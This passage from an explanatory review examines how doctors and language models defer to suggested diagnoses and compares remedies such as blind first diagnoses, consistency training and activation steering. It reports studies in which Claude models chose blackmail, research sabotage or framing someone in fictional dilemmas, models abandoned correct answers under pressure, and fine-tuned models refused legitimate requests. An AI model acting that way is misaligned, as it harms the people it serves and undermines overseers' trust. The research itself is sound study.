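The doctors' certainty predicted their behaviour much better than the list did. In the second experiment, each extra point on the certainty scale was associated with about a third lower odds of changing the diagnosis and 8% fewer requests for information. Certainty was not randomly assigned, and a doctor may be certain because the case is clear. Keeping a diagnosis when the new information is neutral is also reasonable. But more certain doctors rated the same neutral information as stronger support, which is harder to defend.

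Committing to a diagnosis first can protect doctors from other people's mistakes while making their own harder to correct. *Who Goes First?* (2022) found both effects among radiologists working with an AI that was more accurate than they were. Those who saw the AI's findings from the start agreed with it more and relied on it too much when it was wrong. Those who first recorded their own reading rarely changed it, even when the AI disagreed.

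### Hiding a suggestion from a model

A surgeon who has read the letter cannot forget it, but a developer can delete the suggestion and start a new conversation. For the invented case, the procedure might look like this:

1. Remove "appendicitis" from the letter, along with anything else that gives it away, such as a scan request that asks about the appendix. Keep the symptoms, examination findings and test results.
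2. Give this version to the model in a new conversation, and save its ranked diagnoses with the findings for and against each.
3. In another new conversation, present the saved diagnosis and the GP's side by side without saying where either came from. Ask which findings would distinguish them and whether the patient has those findings.
4. Only then take the GP's reliability into account, by raising the odds of appendicitis as much as such letters justify.
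5. If the two diagnoses still compete, show both to the surgeon, with the question or test most likely to settle the matter.

The third step needs a new conversation. Doctors tend to defend a diagnosis they have already given, but the models Ping and colleagues tested accepted false claims more often when a user challenged a correct answer than when the claim came with the question. Showing the model the letter in the same conversation as its blind diagnosis might therefore be worse than showing it at the start.

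Models estimate their own certainty poorly, so the fourth step may need a fixed rule based on how often similar letters have been right.

The first step removes only suggestions that someone stated openly. A GP who suspected appendicitis may have recorded the tenderness but never asked how the pain began, and deleting the diagnosis will not supply the missing answer. Suggestions are even harder to remove from patients' own accounts. Someone who is sure that a chest pain is a pulled muscle will talk about lifting boxes and may barely mention the sweating, so the developer has no single sentence to delete. A model that can ask its own questions may recover some of the lost information, provided that it also asks about other possible causes.

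Experience with doctors suggests that hiding a suggestion from a model should work well when the suggestion is easy to separate from the findings. Telling the model to be independent while the suggestion is still in its prompt should work much less well. Even after the suggestion has been hidden, deference may return as soon as it is added to the prompt.

### A second model for the final diagnosis

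*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports that a patient's wrong belief lowered the accuracy of six older models by 7 to 39 percentage points. It also describes an attempt to separate diagnosis from the conversation with the patient. The researchers turned 1,273 exam questions into consultations. GPT-4o-Mini played the patient, either neutrally or with a firm belief in the most tempting wrong answer. The biased patient still gave the facts that contradicted this belief but played them down. After three rounds of conversation, the model playing the doctor chose one of four answers.

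Three prompts made little difference to accuracy with the biased patient. Asking the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised it by 2.5 to 5.5 points, and asking them to look out for bias changed it by −2.5 to +7.8 points. Asking them to separate objective from subjective information before deciding made four of the six models less accurate. The patient's belief evidently still influenced the models' answers while it remained in their input.

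The researchers also lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. That did not help either, and it reduced the smallest Gemini model's score by another 13.3 points.

The most successful change was having a second model, o1-mini, make the final diagnosis from the record of the conversation. Each pair of figures in the table shows accuracy with the neutral patient, then with the biased one.

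| Model that talked to the patient | Same model diagnosed | o1-mini diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% → 73.8% | 85.2% → 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% → 65.8% | 81.0% → 75.5% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 69.5% → 47.5% | 77.8% → 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% → 48.5% | 78.5% → 67.3% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0% → 25.0% | 78.5% → 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% → 35.5% | 78.3% → 65.8% |
| o1-mini | 87.2% → 85.1% | not applicable |

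With the biased patient, having o1-mini make the diagnosis raised accuracy by about 10 to 39 points for every model except GPT-4o. The gain seems to come from o1-mini's reasoning, which was stronger than that of most of the other models. The researchers credit the separation of conversation from diagnosis, but the models that worked alone also diagnosed from the complete record after the conversation had ended, so the only difference was which model read it.

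Some of the gain came from better diagnosis overall. With Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, o1-mini added 30.3 points when the patient was biased and 17.0 when the patient was neutral, so only the remaining 13.3 points reflect a smaller loss from the patient's bias. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same subtraction leaves 1.5 points.

The last row of the table is stronger evidence against the researchers' explanation. With a biased patient, o1-mini's score fell by only 2.1 points when it conducted the whole consultation, but by 5.5 to 14.8 points when it made the diagnosis from another model's conversation with the patient. Separating the two tasks seems to have made o1-mini more vulnerable, probably because the record contained both the patient's slanted account and the first model's replies to it. The researchers suggest that weaker models may reinforce the patient's story while taking the history.

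Using a second model is therefore not the same as getting a blind diagnosis. To test how much hiding the patient's opinions helps, the researchers would have needed to give the same model the record with and without them.

### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that compared both orders, with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI analysed each case before the doctor answered. In the other, doctors wrote their own answers and then pasted them into the AI together with the case. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that chance could explain. Doctors in the second group had scored 75% before they consulted the AI.

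Seeing the doctor's answers first did seem to affect the AI, even though its instructions were to complete an independent analysis before considering them. With those answers in the prompt, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen any answers and its list was checked against those of a doctor in the other group for the same case. Everett and colleagues looked for this effect only after noticing it in the transcripts, and they compared just 29 cases from each group. The overlap also does not show that the AI became less accurate. It does support the prediction that telling an AI to be independent cannot replace hiding the doctor's answer.

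A follow-up study, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), measured the effect on accuracy. It tested eight models at various reasoning settings, 21 configurations in all, on 61 difficult published cases. Each configuration diagnosed every case 20 times alone, 20 times with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, and 20 times with a misleading version that left out the right diagnosis and recommended the wrong next steps. The researchers again told the models not to copy the doctor.

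On average, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when given the expert's list and 5.4 points less often when given the misleading version. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5, it was 10.4 points without reasoning and 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings.

As with the lists that Kämmer and colleagues gave to students, these averages seem to favour showing the model the doctor's list, as long as the list contains the right diagnosis in more than about a fifth of cases. But a doctor who has already listed the right diagnosis learns little when the model copies it. The model is most useful when the doctor has missed the diagnosis, and showing it the doctor's list made it less accurate in those cases.

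The 2006 paper on test readings proposed a fairer comparison, which here means combining the doctor's list with the model's. The combined list includes the right diagnosis whenever the doctor's list does, whether or not the model saw that list. When the doctor's list lacks the right diagnosis, a model that hasn't seen the list supplies it more often than one that has. By this measure, hiding the doctor's list from the model is at least as good on average in both situations. However, the doctor still has to choose from the combined list, which may be harder. All 21 configurations ranked the right diagnosis first more often after seeing the expert's list, though Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether this came from better reasoning or from copying.

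Having the AI answer first protects it from the doctor's mistakes but exposes the doctor to the AI's mistakes. Software could avoid both problems by hiding each answer from the other party until both are complete. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, that would have meant withholding the doctor's answers until the AI had finished its own analysis.

### When the model finally sees the suggestion

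Lopez and colleagues also tested what happens when a simulated clinician disagrees with a model that has already committed to a diagnosis. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model's choice was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if it was right. They counted only cases where the model's list already included the right diagnosis.

GPT-4o switched to the right diagnosis every time and to the wrong one 97.0% of the time, so its own first answer gave it almost no protection. GPT-5 behaved very differently depending on how much it reasoned:

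| GPT-5 | Accepts the right diagnosis | Accepts the wrong diagnosis | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.21 | −0.50 |
| With more reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 0.90 | 1.09 |

Reasoning made GPT-5 far less likely to accept any suggestion, but no better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. The slight drop in d′ may mean little, because the two acceptance rates come from different cases, and the right suggestions appeared only in cases the model had got wrong. A test with only wrong suggestions would not have shown that GPT-5 with reasoning rejected most corrections.

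The right way to handle a blind first diagnosis therefore depends on the model. GPT-4o would probably abandon it as soon as a doctor objected, so the software should save it where the conversation cannot change it. GPT-5 with reasoning would probably keep it even when the objection was correct, so the doctor should treat it as a separate opinion rather than try to change it. Lopez and colleagues give similar advice.

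A developer cannot always hide the suggestion, since the doctor may type it into the same message as the symptoms. Lopez and colleagues tried adding a line in which the doctor says they are unsure. For GPT-5 without reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash, this recovered the accuracy lost to the misleading list when a response counted as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on the model's list. It did little to make either model rank the right diagnosis first. The added line did not reduce the benefit of the expert's list.

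## Training with contrasting cases and feedback

Hiding a suggestion works only when someone can separate it from the facts of the case. Otherwise the doctor or model has to judge the suggestion on its merits, and training might prepare them to do that. The seminars described earlier taught doctors about bias but barely improved their diagnoses. In a trial in Brazil, doctors instead learned more about particular diseases, and a week later they made fewer errors in diagnosing them.

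### Two hours on look-alike diseases

Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, studied 91 second-year internal medicine residents at eight teaching hospitals. In the first phase, the residents were randomly assigned to spend two hours on written cases of diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. For each case, they wrote down a diagnosis, turned the page to a table of alternatives, and applied guided reflection to each one.

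To focus on what separates the diseases, the residents next underlined the findings that several diagnoses share and circled those that belong to only one. In the case of the twisted ovary, the surgeon would underline the vomiting, which fits both diagnoses, and circle the sudden pain that comes in waves. The residents then listed the discriminating features, meaning the findings that help decide between the diagnoses. Afterwards, they received the same tables filled in by four experts and marked the discriminating features they had missed.

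A week later, the researchers tried to mislead them. In what looked like a separate study, the residents judged how likely the stated diagnosis was in each of five cases. Four were fillers. The fifth, again assigned at random, was either acute viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice, or inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea. The third phase followed immediately, and everyone diagnosed six new cases. Three looked like hepatitis and three like inflammatory bowel disease, but all six patients had something else.

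Mamede and colleagues called residents "immunised" if their training had covered the same group of diseases as the misleading case. On the three cases that resembled the misleading one, immunised residents scored 0.40 out of 1 and the others 0.24, a difference of 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27). On the other three cases, immunised residents scored 0.36 and the others 0.41, not a significant difference. Residents without this training also gave the misleading disease as their answer twice as often.

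Knowing more about diseases helps only when something has misled the doctor. Mamede and colleagues suggest this is because a doctor who knows well the features that distinguish one disease from another is less likely to overlook them when a recent case brings the wrong diagnosis to mind.

Much of the puzzle disappears once we check which diseases each group had studied. A resident who studied jaundice and then saw the hepatitis case counts as immunised, but that resident's other three cases involved diarrhoea, which the resident had not studied. For the residents who do not count as immunised, it was the other way round. The same four scores, rearranged, look like this:

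| | After a misleading look-alike case | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases the residents had studied | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Diseases they had not studied | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Training was therefore associated with a gain of 0.16 after a misleading case and 0.05 without one. Residents did better on the diseases they had studied, averaging roughly 0.40 against 0.30 on the others, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). It is less certain whether training helped more when something had misled them. The test for this amounts to comparing the two groups' overall scores, 0.38 and 0.33, and chance could explain that difference (p = 0.17). The trial is good evidence for teaching what separates similar diseases, but weaker evidence that such teaching blocks bias in particular.

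A related experiment supports the proposed mechanism. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* reports that 62 Dutch residents saw misleading cases, diagnosed similar ones, and then took a rapid test of which findings belong to which disease. Those who knew more discriminating features gave the misleading diagnosis an average of 0.35 times in four cases, compared with 0.97 times for those who knew fewer. The researchers could not assign this knowledge at random, so the better-informed residents may have differed in other ways. The bias is also hard to produce. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports an attempt to induce it in residents that yielded too few biased errors to reproduce the effect.

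Mamede and colleagues chose the word "immunise" partly because they expected the training to protect against bias only for the diseases taught. Studying jaundice would not help with abdominal pain, so a medical school would need a set of exercises for each common complaint, and probably repeated sessions. The trial tested availability bias, and nobody suggested hepatitis to the residents as a diagnosis, so we can only infer that the same training would help them resist a suggestion.

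### Predictions for models

If the findings from the residents also apply to models, training a model on the features that distinguish similar diseases should work better than training it to be sceptical in general. The protection should also extend only to the diseases and kinds of suggestion in the training examples, unless those examples are varied.

The first prediction depends on whether the model lacks knowledge of the diseases. The residents scored well under 50% on average, so they had much to learn. A model that already knows the diseases but defers to users has less to gain from this training.

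Research on teaching doctors also suggests that the order of examples matters. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* describes studies in which students learned to read ECGs better by practising a mix of diagnoses than by practising one at a time, since a learner can only contrast look-alikes that appear together. But *Evaluating the effect of instruction and practice schedule*, another ECG study, found signs that mixing helps only after students have mastered the basics.

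The nearest equivalent for models is a training method described in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026), which penalises a model for giving the same answer to two similar medical images that have different labels. The model became more accurate, but the effect was smaller and less certain on a measure of whether it used the image to reach the right answer. Nobody suggested a diagnosis to the model in these tests, so they show that contrasting look-alikes can teach a model to diagnose, but not that it makes a model less deferential.

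### Correcting false premises

The simplest way to train a model against deference is to fine-tune it on examples of the answers it should give. Suppose a user asks for a leaflet explaining why paracetamol is safer than acetaminophen. These are two names for the same drug, so the developer writes an answer that says so and declines to write the leaflet. Training then adjusts the model to make each word of that answer more probable. The quantity it reduces is

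loss = −Σ ln(probability of each correct next word)

The correct next word adds 2.3 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 10%, but only 0.1 if the model gives it 90%. After a few hundred such examples, the model should also correct similar requests it has not seen.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this with real drug names in *When helpfulness backfires*. They asked five models for persuasive letters telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic version instead. The two names in each request referred to the same drug, and earlier work had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still each wrote all 50 letters, and Llama3-8B wrote 47. Llama3-70B refused the most requests, but only 21 of the 50.

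Two hints in the prompt helped a lot. One gave the model permission to refuse, and the other told it to recall how the two names were related before answering. With both hints, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and explained why. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on 300 answers that larger models had given with the hints, pairing each answer with the original request without the hints. They tested the fine-tuned models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training examples.

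| | Refused before training | Refused after training | Refused for the right reason after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 100% | 79% |
| Llama3-8B | 30% | 99% | 70% |

The models also refused similar requests about singers, writers and places that have two names. Their scores on ten general and medical benchmarks hardly changed. But when Chen and colleagues gave them 20 legitimate requests, such as letters about real drug recalls, GPT-4o-mini fulfilled only 15 and Llama3-8B only 12. The researchers consider this a reasonable balance because the models explained their refusals. The unfulfilled requests still suggest that the training partly taught the models to refuse letters of this kind, which the benchmarks could not show.

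The task also differs greatly from diagnosis. Two names for one drug mean the same thing for every patient, so a model can reject the request without weighing any evidence. A GP's diagnosis of appendicitis is right for some patients and wrong for others, and only the findings can show which. The experiment also didn't have anyone argue with the models after they refused. It shows that a small amount of training can make a model act on an established fact it has already learned, but diagnoses are seldom that certain.

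### Making the user's opinion uninformative

A model trained only on false premises may learn to reject true ones too. An older method avoids this by making the user right in some examples and wrong in others, so that the user's opinion doesn't predict the correct answer. A medical version might use the statement that sudden pain is more typical of ovarian torsion than of appendicitis. The user would agree with the statement in one example and disagree in another, and the correct answer would be the same in both.

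Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, generated such examples from 17 public datasets and trained four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM on them. They then tested the models on wrong sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before training, the models rejected most of these sums when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user said they were correct. After training, the three larger models rejected nearly all of them in both cases, although the training examples contained no mathematics.

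The smallest model did the opposite and accepted every wrong sum. Wei and colleagues think it was too small to distinguish true statements from false ones. A model that cannot do this cannot learn that truth is independent of the user's opinion, and may learn to answer at random instead. The researchers therefore removed the examples that each model got wrong when the prompt included no user opinion. When they left those examples in, one of the larger models also behaved erratically.

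This resembles the finding that mixed practice helps students only once they know the basics. For a diagnostic model, it means teaching the medicine first, then training against deference on cases the model can already solve alone.

### Rewarding the same answer with and without a suggestion

Consistency training uses the model's own answers as training targets, so nobody has to write the correct answers. The developer saves the model's answer to a case without a suggestion, then adds a suggestion and trains the model to give the same answer. If the model diagnoses torsion without the GP's letter, it learns to diagnose torsion when the letter says "appendicitis".

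Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tried this on GPT-3.5. They added randomly chosen answer suggestions to questions, some of them right, and trained the model to repeat the reasoning it had written without the suggestions. They then tested it on new subjects and on eight other kinds of misleading material. They gave a comparison model the same amount of extra training on ordinary questions and its own answers. For five of the nine tests, the table shows the percentage of the time that the misleading material changed the answer, after subtracting wrong answers the model would have given anyway.

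| Misleading material | Before training | Comparison model | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| An irrelevant fact points to an answer | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Model must explain a wrong answer attributed to it | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |

Training on one kind of suggestion reduced that problem by 86% on new subjects and reduced the eight untrained problems by an average of 37%. Those eight problems also fell by 12% in the comparison model, so part of the gain may have come from extra training of any kind. Chua and colleagues worded the suggestion in 64 different ways, and when they used only one wording, the reduction on untrained problems was only 20%.

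The last row is discouraging for diagnosis. The training was much better at teaching GPT-3.5 to disregard unsupported opinions than to recognize bad arguments, and colleagues and patients usually give reasons. A GP who suspects appendicitis, for example, may point to the tenderness low on the right side.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) repeated the method on newer models and compared it with alternatives. One variant trains the model's internal activity, instead of its words, to match what it would have been without the suggestion. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and increases the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. A third alternative used old example answers from GPT-3.5. The table shows how often models avoided a wrong answer that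 the user had suggested.

| Model | Before | Consistent words | Consistent internal activity | DPO | Old answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% | 81.4% |

Both forms of consistency training helped, but only slightly for the strongest model, which already resisted most suggestions. DPO was the best method for the smallest model and the worst for the largest. Training on the old answers did broader damage, reducing Gemini's accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.3% to 66.4%, probably because it pulled Gemini towards the standard of a much weaker model.

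A more basic problem with consistency training in diagnosis is that it treats the suggestion as irrelevant, but a GP's letter is evidence. In the invented case, a perfectly consistent model would leave the probability of appendicitis at 30% when the letter justified 56%. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn to ignore too much. The method is better suited to pressure that carries no information, such as a patient repeating the same belief for the third time, because the right answer is then the one the model gave before.

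The method also reproduces the model's unaided answers, including the wrong ones. If the model wrongly diagnoses appendicitis without the letter, consistency training teaches it to give the same diagnosis when a colleague suggests torsion.

### Rewards and the mix of suggestions

Preference training and reinforcement learning use a score instead of a fixed answer. In DPO, the developer might pair an answer that accepts "appendicitis" because the letter gives that diagnosis with one that explains why the sudden onset favours torsion. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each case, a program scores the final diagnoses against the verified one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

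Scoring answers by human approval can reward agreement, which is how some of the deference arose. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) adds that a reasoning model can construct a medical justification for a user's wrong suggestion. Chua and colleagues had found the same in GPT-3.5. On one set of questions, 27.2% of its explanations argued coherently for a wrong answer that the prompt had encouraged, and consistency training reduced this to 15.1%. A rater who cannot check the medicine might approve of such an argument. Scoring the final diagnosis against surgical findings or a confirmed test result avoids that problem, as long as the verified diagnosis is correct.

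Even an accurate score can teach the wrong level of trust. A model that earns a point for each correct judgement will tend towards the acceptance threshold that suits its training cases, and that threshold depends on how many of the suggestions are right. Take a model that can tell right suggestions from wrong ones as well as the residents tested by van den Berge and colleagues, with a d′ of 1.07. If only 10% of the suggestions in training are right, the best threshold is

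c = ln(0.9 / 0.1) / 1.07 = 2.05

At that threshold, the model accepts about 6% of correct suggestions. If it receives letters from GPs who are right 80% of the time, it will judge about 25% of the letters correctly, compared with 82% at the best threshold for those letters. The training cases should therefore include right and wrong suggestions in realistic proportions. Alternatively, the prompt should state how reliable the source is, and training should vary that figure.

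A training set modelled on the Brazilian exercise could use pairs of cases with the same letter. In one pair, both letters give "appendicitis" as the diagnosis, and both patients have vomiting and pain low on the right side. In one case the pain began around the navel and moved, and the correct diagnosis is appendicitis. In the other it began suddenly and came in waves, and the correct diagnosis is torsion. Because the letters are the same, the model can earn the reward in both cases only by using the features that distinguish them. Other pairs would have to vary the disease, the source and the wording.

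### Training against pressure on medical questions

*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of the first prediction. The test used 800 medical questions that three strong models had all answered correctly. When a model gave the right answer, a simulated user challenged it three times. The user either asked for repeated checks, spoke as a senior doctor, offered a plausible but false argument, or claimed that a wrong answer was safer for the patient.

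The models often gave up right answers when challenged. GPT-4o was right 97.9% of the time at first, but kept only 41.5% of its right answers after three challenges. The senior doctor was the most effective challenger, overturning 96.2% of GPT-4o's right answers. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model with specialist medical training, started with more right answers than Llama-3.1-8B but kept only 7.2% of them, compared with 1.6% for Llama.

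Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on conversations in which a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept the right answer under pressure and explained why. Afterwards, Llama kept 99.8% of its right answers. When they trained it on DeepSeek-R1's good medical reasoning without the challenges, it kept 6.4%.

This result counts against the prediction that medical content would work better than training in resistance. But the good reasoning was not an exercise in contrasting similar diseases, and the test counted only questions that the model had answered correctly, so missing knowledge could hardly have been the main problem. The result fits the idea that a model with enough knowledge but misplaced trust needs practice in handling challenges.

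The training also made the model harder to correct. Xiao and colleagues gave models valid clinical evidence when the models' first answer was wrong. They compared their method with two others that train models both to resist and to accept persuasion. The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates.

| Training method | Accepts a valid correction | Gives up a right answer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
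| DuET-PD | 98.0% | 88.8% | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| PBT | 78.4% | 38.6% | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Training under pressure | 59.7% | 0.2% | 3.2 | 1.4 |

Training under pressure greatly raised the model's threshold for accepting corrections, and it rejected 40% of valid ones. It had not simply learned to reject everything, because it was also by far the best at distinguishing valid corrections from wrong suggestions. This result probably overstates how well it would do so in diagnosis. The valid corrections came with new evidence, while the wrong suggestions came with pressure or false arguments, and the training had apparently included the same kinds of challenge. In diagnosis, a referral letter that reaches the wrong conclusion often contains true findings that partly support it.

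The questions were also easy for strong models, and the trained model was small. Llama's accuracy before any challenge to its answers rose from 68.3% to 76.9%, so the training also taught it some medicine or exam technique. A leading model of late 2026 might benefit less from this training but could still lose as much of its willingness to accept corrections.

### How far training carries over

Some evidence goes against the prediction that protection will be narrow. The model Xiao and colleagues trained also held its answers better on four sets of general questions outside medicine, where its stability rose from 25–50% to 63–86%. The training by Chua and colleagues carried over to some kinds of misleading material but hardly at all to others.

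Anthropic's work on a different fault shows that a model can improve on a test that resembles its training without behaving better more broadly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why some Claude models chose to blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced misconduct on the test from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more examples. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits of a wider range of behaviour.

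A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked better. These conversations were quite unlike the test, but they reduced misconduct on it as much as the larger set did, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on them also did best in the audits. The quality of the answers mattered too. Misconduct was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles more closely.

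Blackmail and deference have different causes, so these percentages don't predict how well a diagnostic model would respond. But the comparison suggests that the answers in its training examples should explain how the onset of pain separates the two diseases and how much weight the GP's opinion deserves, because the model could apply that reasoning to other cases, while "this is not appendicitis" covers only one. The Brazilian residents worked on similar explanations when they compared their tables with those of the experts.

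Models also improved faster on the dilemmas when Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety training, without changing what users asked for. For diagnosis, the equivalent would be to put the suggestion sometimes in a referral letter, sometimes in the patient's story and sometimes in an objection after the model has answered. A developer who trains and tests only on referral letters will not find out whether the model still gives way to a worried patient.

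Later training may weaken the effect. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from documents about Claude's principles survived further reinforcement learning, but that training was aimed at safe behaviour. Anthropic's later *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* did not test whether its improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers often put a diagnostic model through such training after correcting it, for example to make it better at ordering tests or friendlier to patients.

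## Steering a model's internal activity

Steering adjusts a model's internal activity each time it answers, without permanently changing the model as training does. It has no counterpart in medical education, because nobody can directly reduce a surgeon's tendency to agree with GPs, so the clinician trials cannot predict whether steering works. They do suggest checking whether a remedy improves discrimination (d′) or only raises the acceptance threshold (c), so that the diagnostician accepts fewer suggestions, whether correct or not.

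### How steering works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, it represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, the list has 4,096 numbers. This list is the model's activity at that layer, written h. Steering then takes four steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the model defers. Both might contain the GP's letter and the findings, but one ends with the model accepting "appendicitis" and the other with the model rejecting it.
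2. Run the model on all the prompts and save h at one layer.
3. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction, v = average h when deferring − average h when not deferring.
4. When the model answers a new case, replace h at that layer with h − αv, and let the later layers continue from there.

The number α sets the steering strength. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so a hospital that rents a commercial model would have to ask the developer to do it.

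Suppose a toy model's activity consists of two numbers. The first measures how well the findings fit the suggested diagnosis, and the second measures how strongly the model leans towards agreeing. The model accepts the suggestion if their sum is above zero. If the average activity is (−1, 4) when the model defers and (−1, 0) when it does not, then v is (0, 4). The table shows what happens to two new patients whose letters both say "appendicitis".

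| α | Patient with torsion (wrong letter) | Patient with appendicitis (right letter) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−2, 3), total 1, accepts | (2, 3), total 5, accepts |
| 0.5 | (−2, 1), total −1, rejects | (2, 1), total 3, accepts |
| 1 | (−2, −1), total −3, rejects | (2, −1), total 1, accepts |
| 1.5 | (−2, −3), total −5, rejects | (2, −3), total −1, rejects |

Moderate steering corrects the mistake, but stronger steering makes the model reject the right letter too. Steering subtracts the same amount from both totals, so they stay four points apart. In this toy model, steering can therefore change only the threshold. In real models, later layers may respond differently to the same steering.

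### Early results

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their direction from multiple-choice questions in which one answer matched the user's stated opinion. Subtracting it lowered the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave to the matching answer from 63% to 56%. But adding the direction, which should have raised that probability, also lowered it, to 60%. Some of this may be noise, because there were only 50 test questions. The results were more consistent for free-form answers from a smaller Llama 2, which scored an average of 0.58 on a ten-point sycophancy scale without steering, 0.26 after subtraction and 1.26 after addition.

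Panickssery and colleagues describe the effect on general ability as minimal. On a general knowledge test with two options per question, the average probability the model assigned to the right answer fell from 63% to 58%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing.

*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports larger effects on deference to authority. Steering reduced this deference in all 30 configurations, and in one, Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 57.0% to 25.3%. That drop does not show whether the model still accepted correct answers from an authority.

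### One direction for all agreement

If the prompts in step 1 contain only wrong suggestions, the model agrees with the user every time it defers, so the direction may capture agreement in general.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) checked for this by having users state opposite views on each topic. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, playing a friend in casual conversation, agreed about 93% of the time on matters of taste, such as whether cats or dogs are better, whichever side the user took. It agreed about as often with true statements, such as that the Earth is round. Steering reduced agreement on matters of taste by 89% and agreement with true statements by 14%.

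The direction was therefore partly selective, but steering with it only worsened the model's responses to factual statements. The model had accepted fewer than 6% of the false ones before steering, so there was almost nothing to correct. A test that used only false statements would not have shown this harm.

The results also depended on the prompt. Under a neutral prompt, agreement on the matters of taste was only 5% without steering. Steering under that prompt cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, while under the casual prompt it cut agreement by 3%. A diagnostic model normally has a clinical prompt, which is closer to the neutral one.

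### Separating true agreement from sycophancy

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate directions for agreeing with a wrong user, agreeing with a right user, and praising the user. They mainly used sums and simple facts that the models answered correctly when the user gave no opinion. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a wrong user and agreeing with a right user were almost identical in the early layers but nearly at right angles by layer 25.

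Steering along the sycophantic direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the largest change in any other behaviour averaged 1.0 point. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 7.1 and 0.6 points.

A third number in the toy model shows how such selective steering could work. Suppose it is 3 when the model agrees despite the findings and 0 when it agrees because of them. Suppose also that later layers treat negative numbers as zero, as parts of many neural networks roughly do. Subtracting 3 then removes the push towards the wrong letter but has no effect for the right letter, because later layers treat the resulting −3 as 0. This makes the model better at telling the two letters apart.

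The experiment supports this possibility only indirectly, because it made models more sycophantic and a developer wants to make them less so. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered the models towards sycophancy because the unsteered models almost never agreed with wrong answers on the simple questions. The models' genuine agreement hardly changed. On harder questions about popular misconceptions, Qwen agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time before steering. The effects of steering on these questions were still selective, but less pronounced.

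Buchan's results show why a separate direction may be hard to use. The two kinds of agreement produced distinct patterns of activity in Llama, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both. Buchan suggests that steering individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between words, might work better. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) takes that approach and targets only changes from a right answer to a wrong one, treating changes from wrong to right as desirable. But *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that the search for a direction can also fail.

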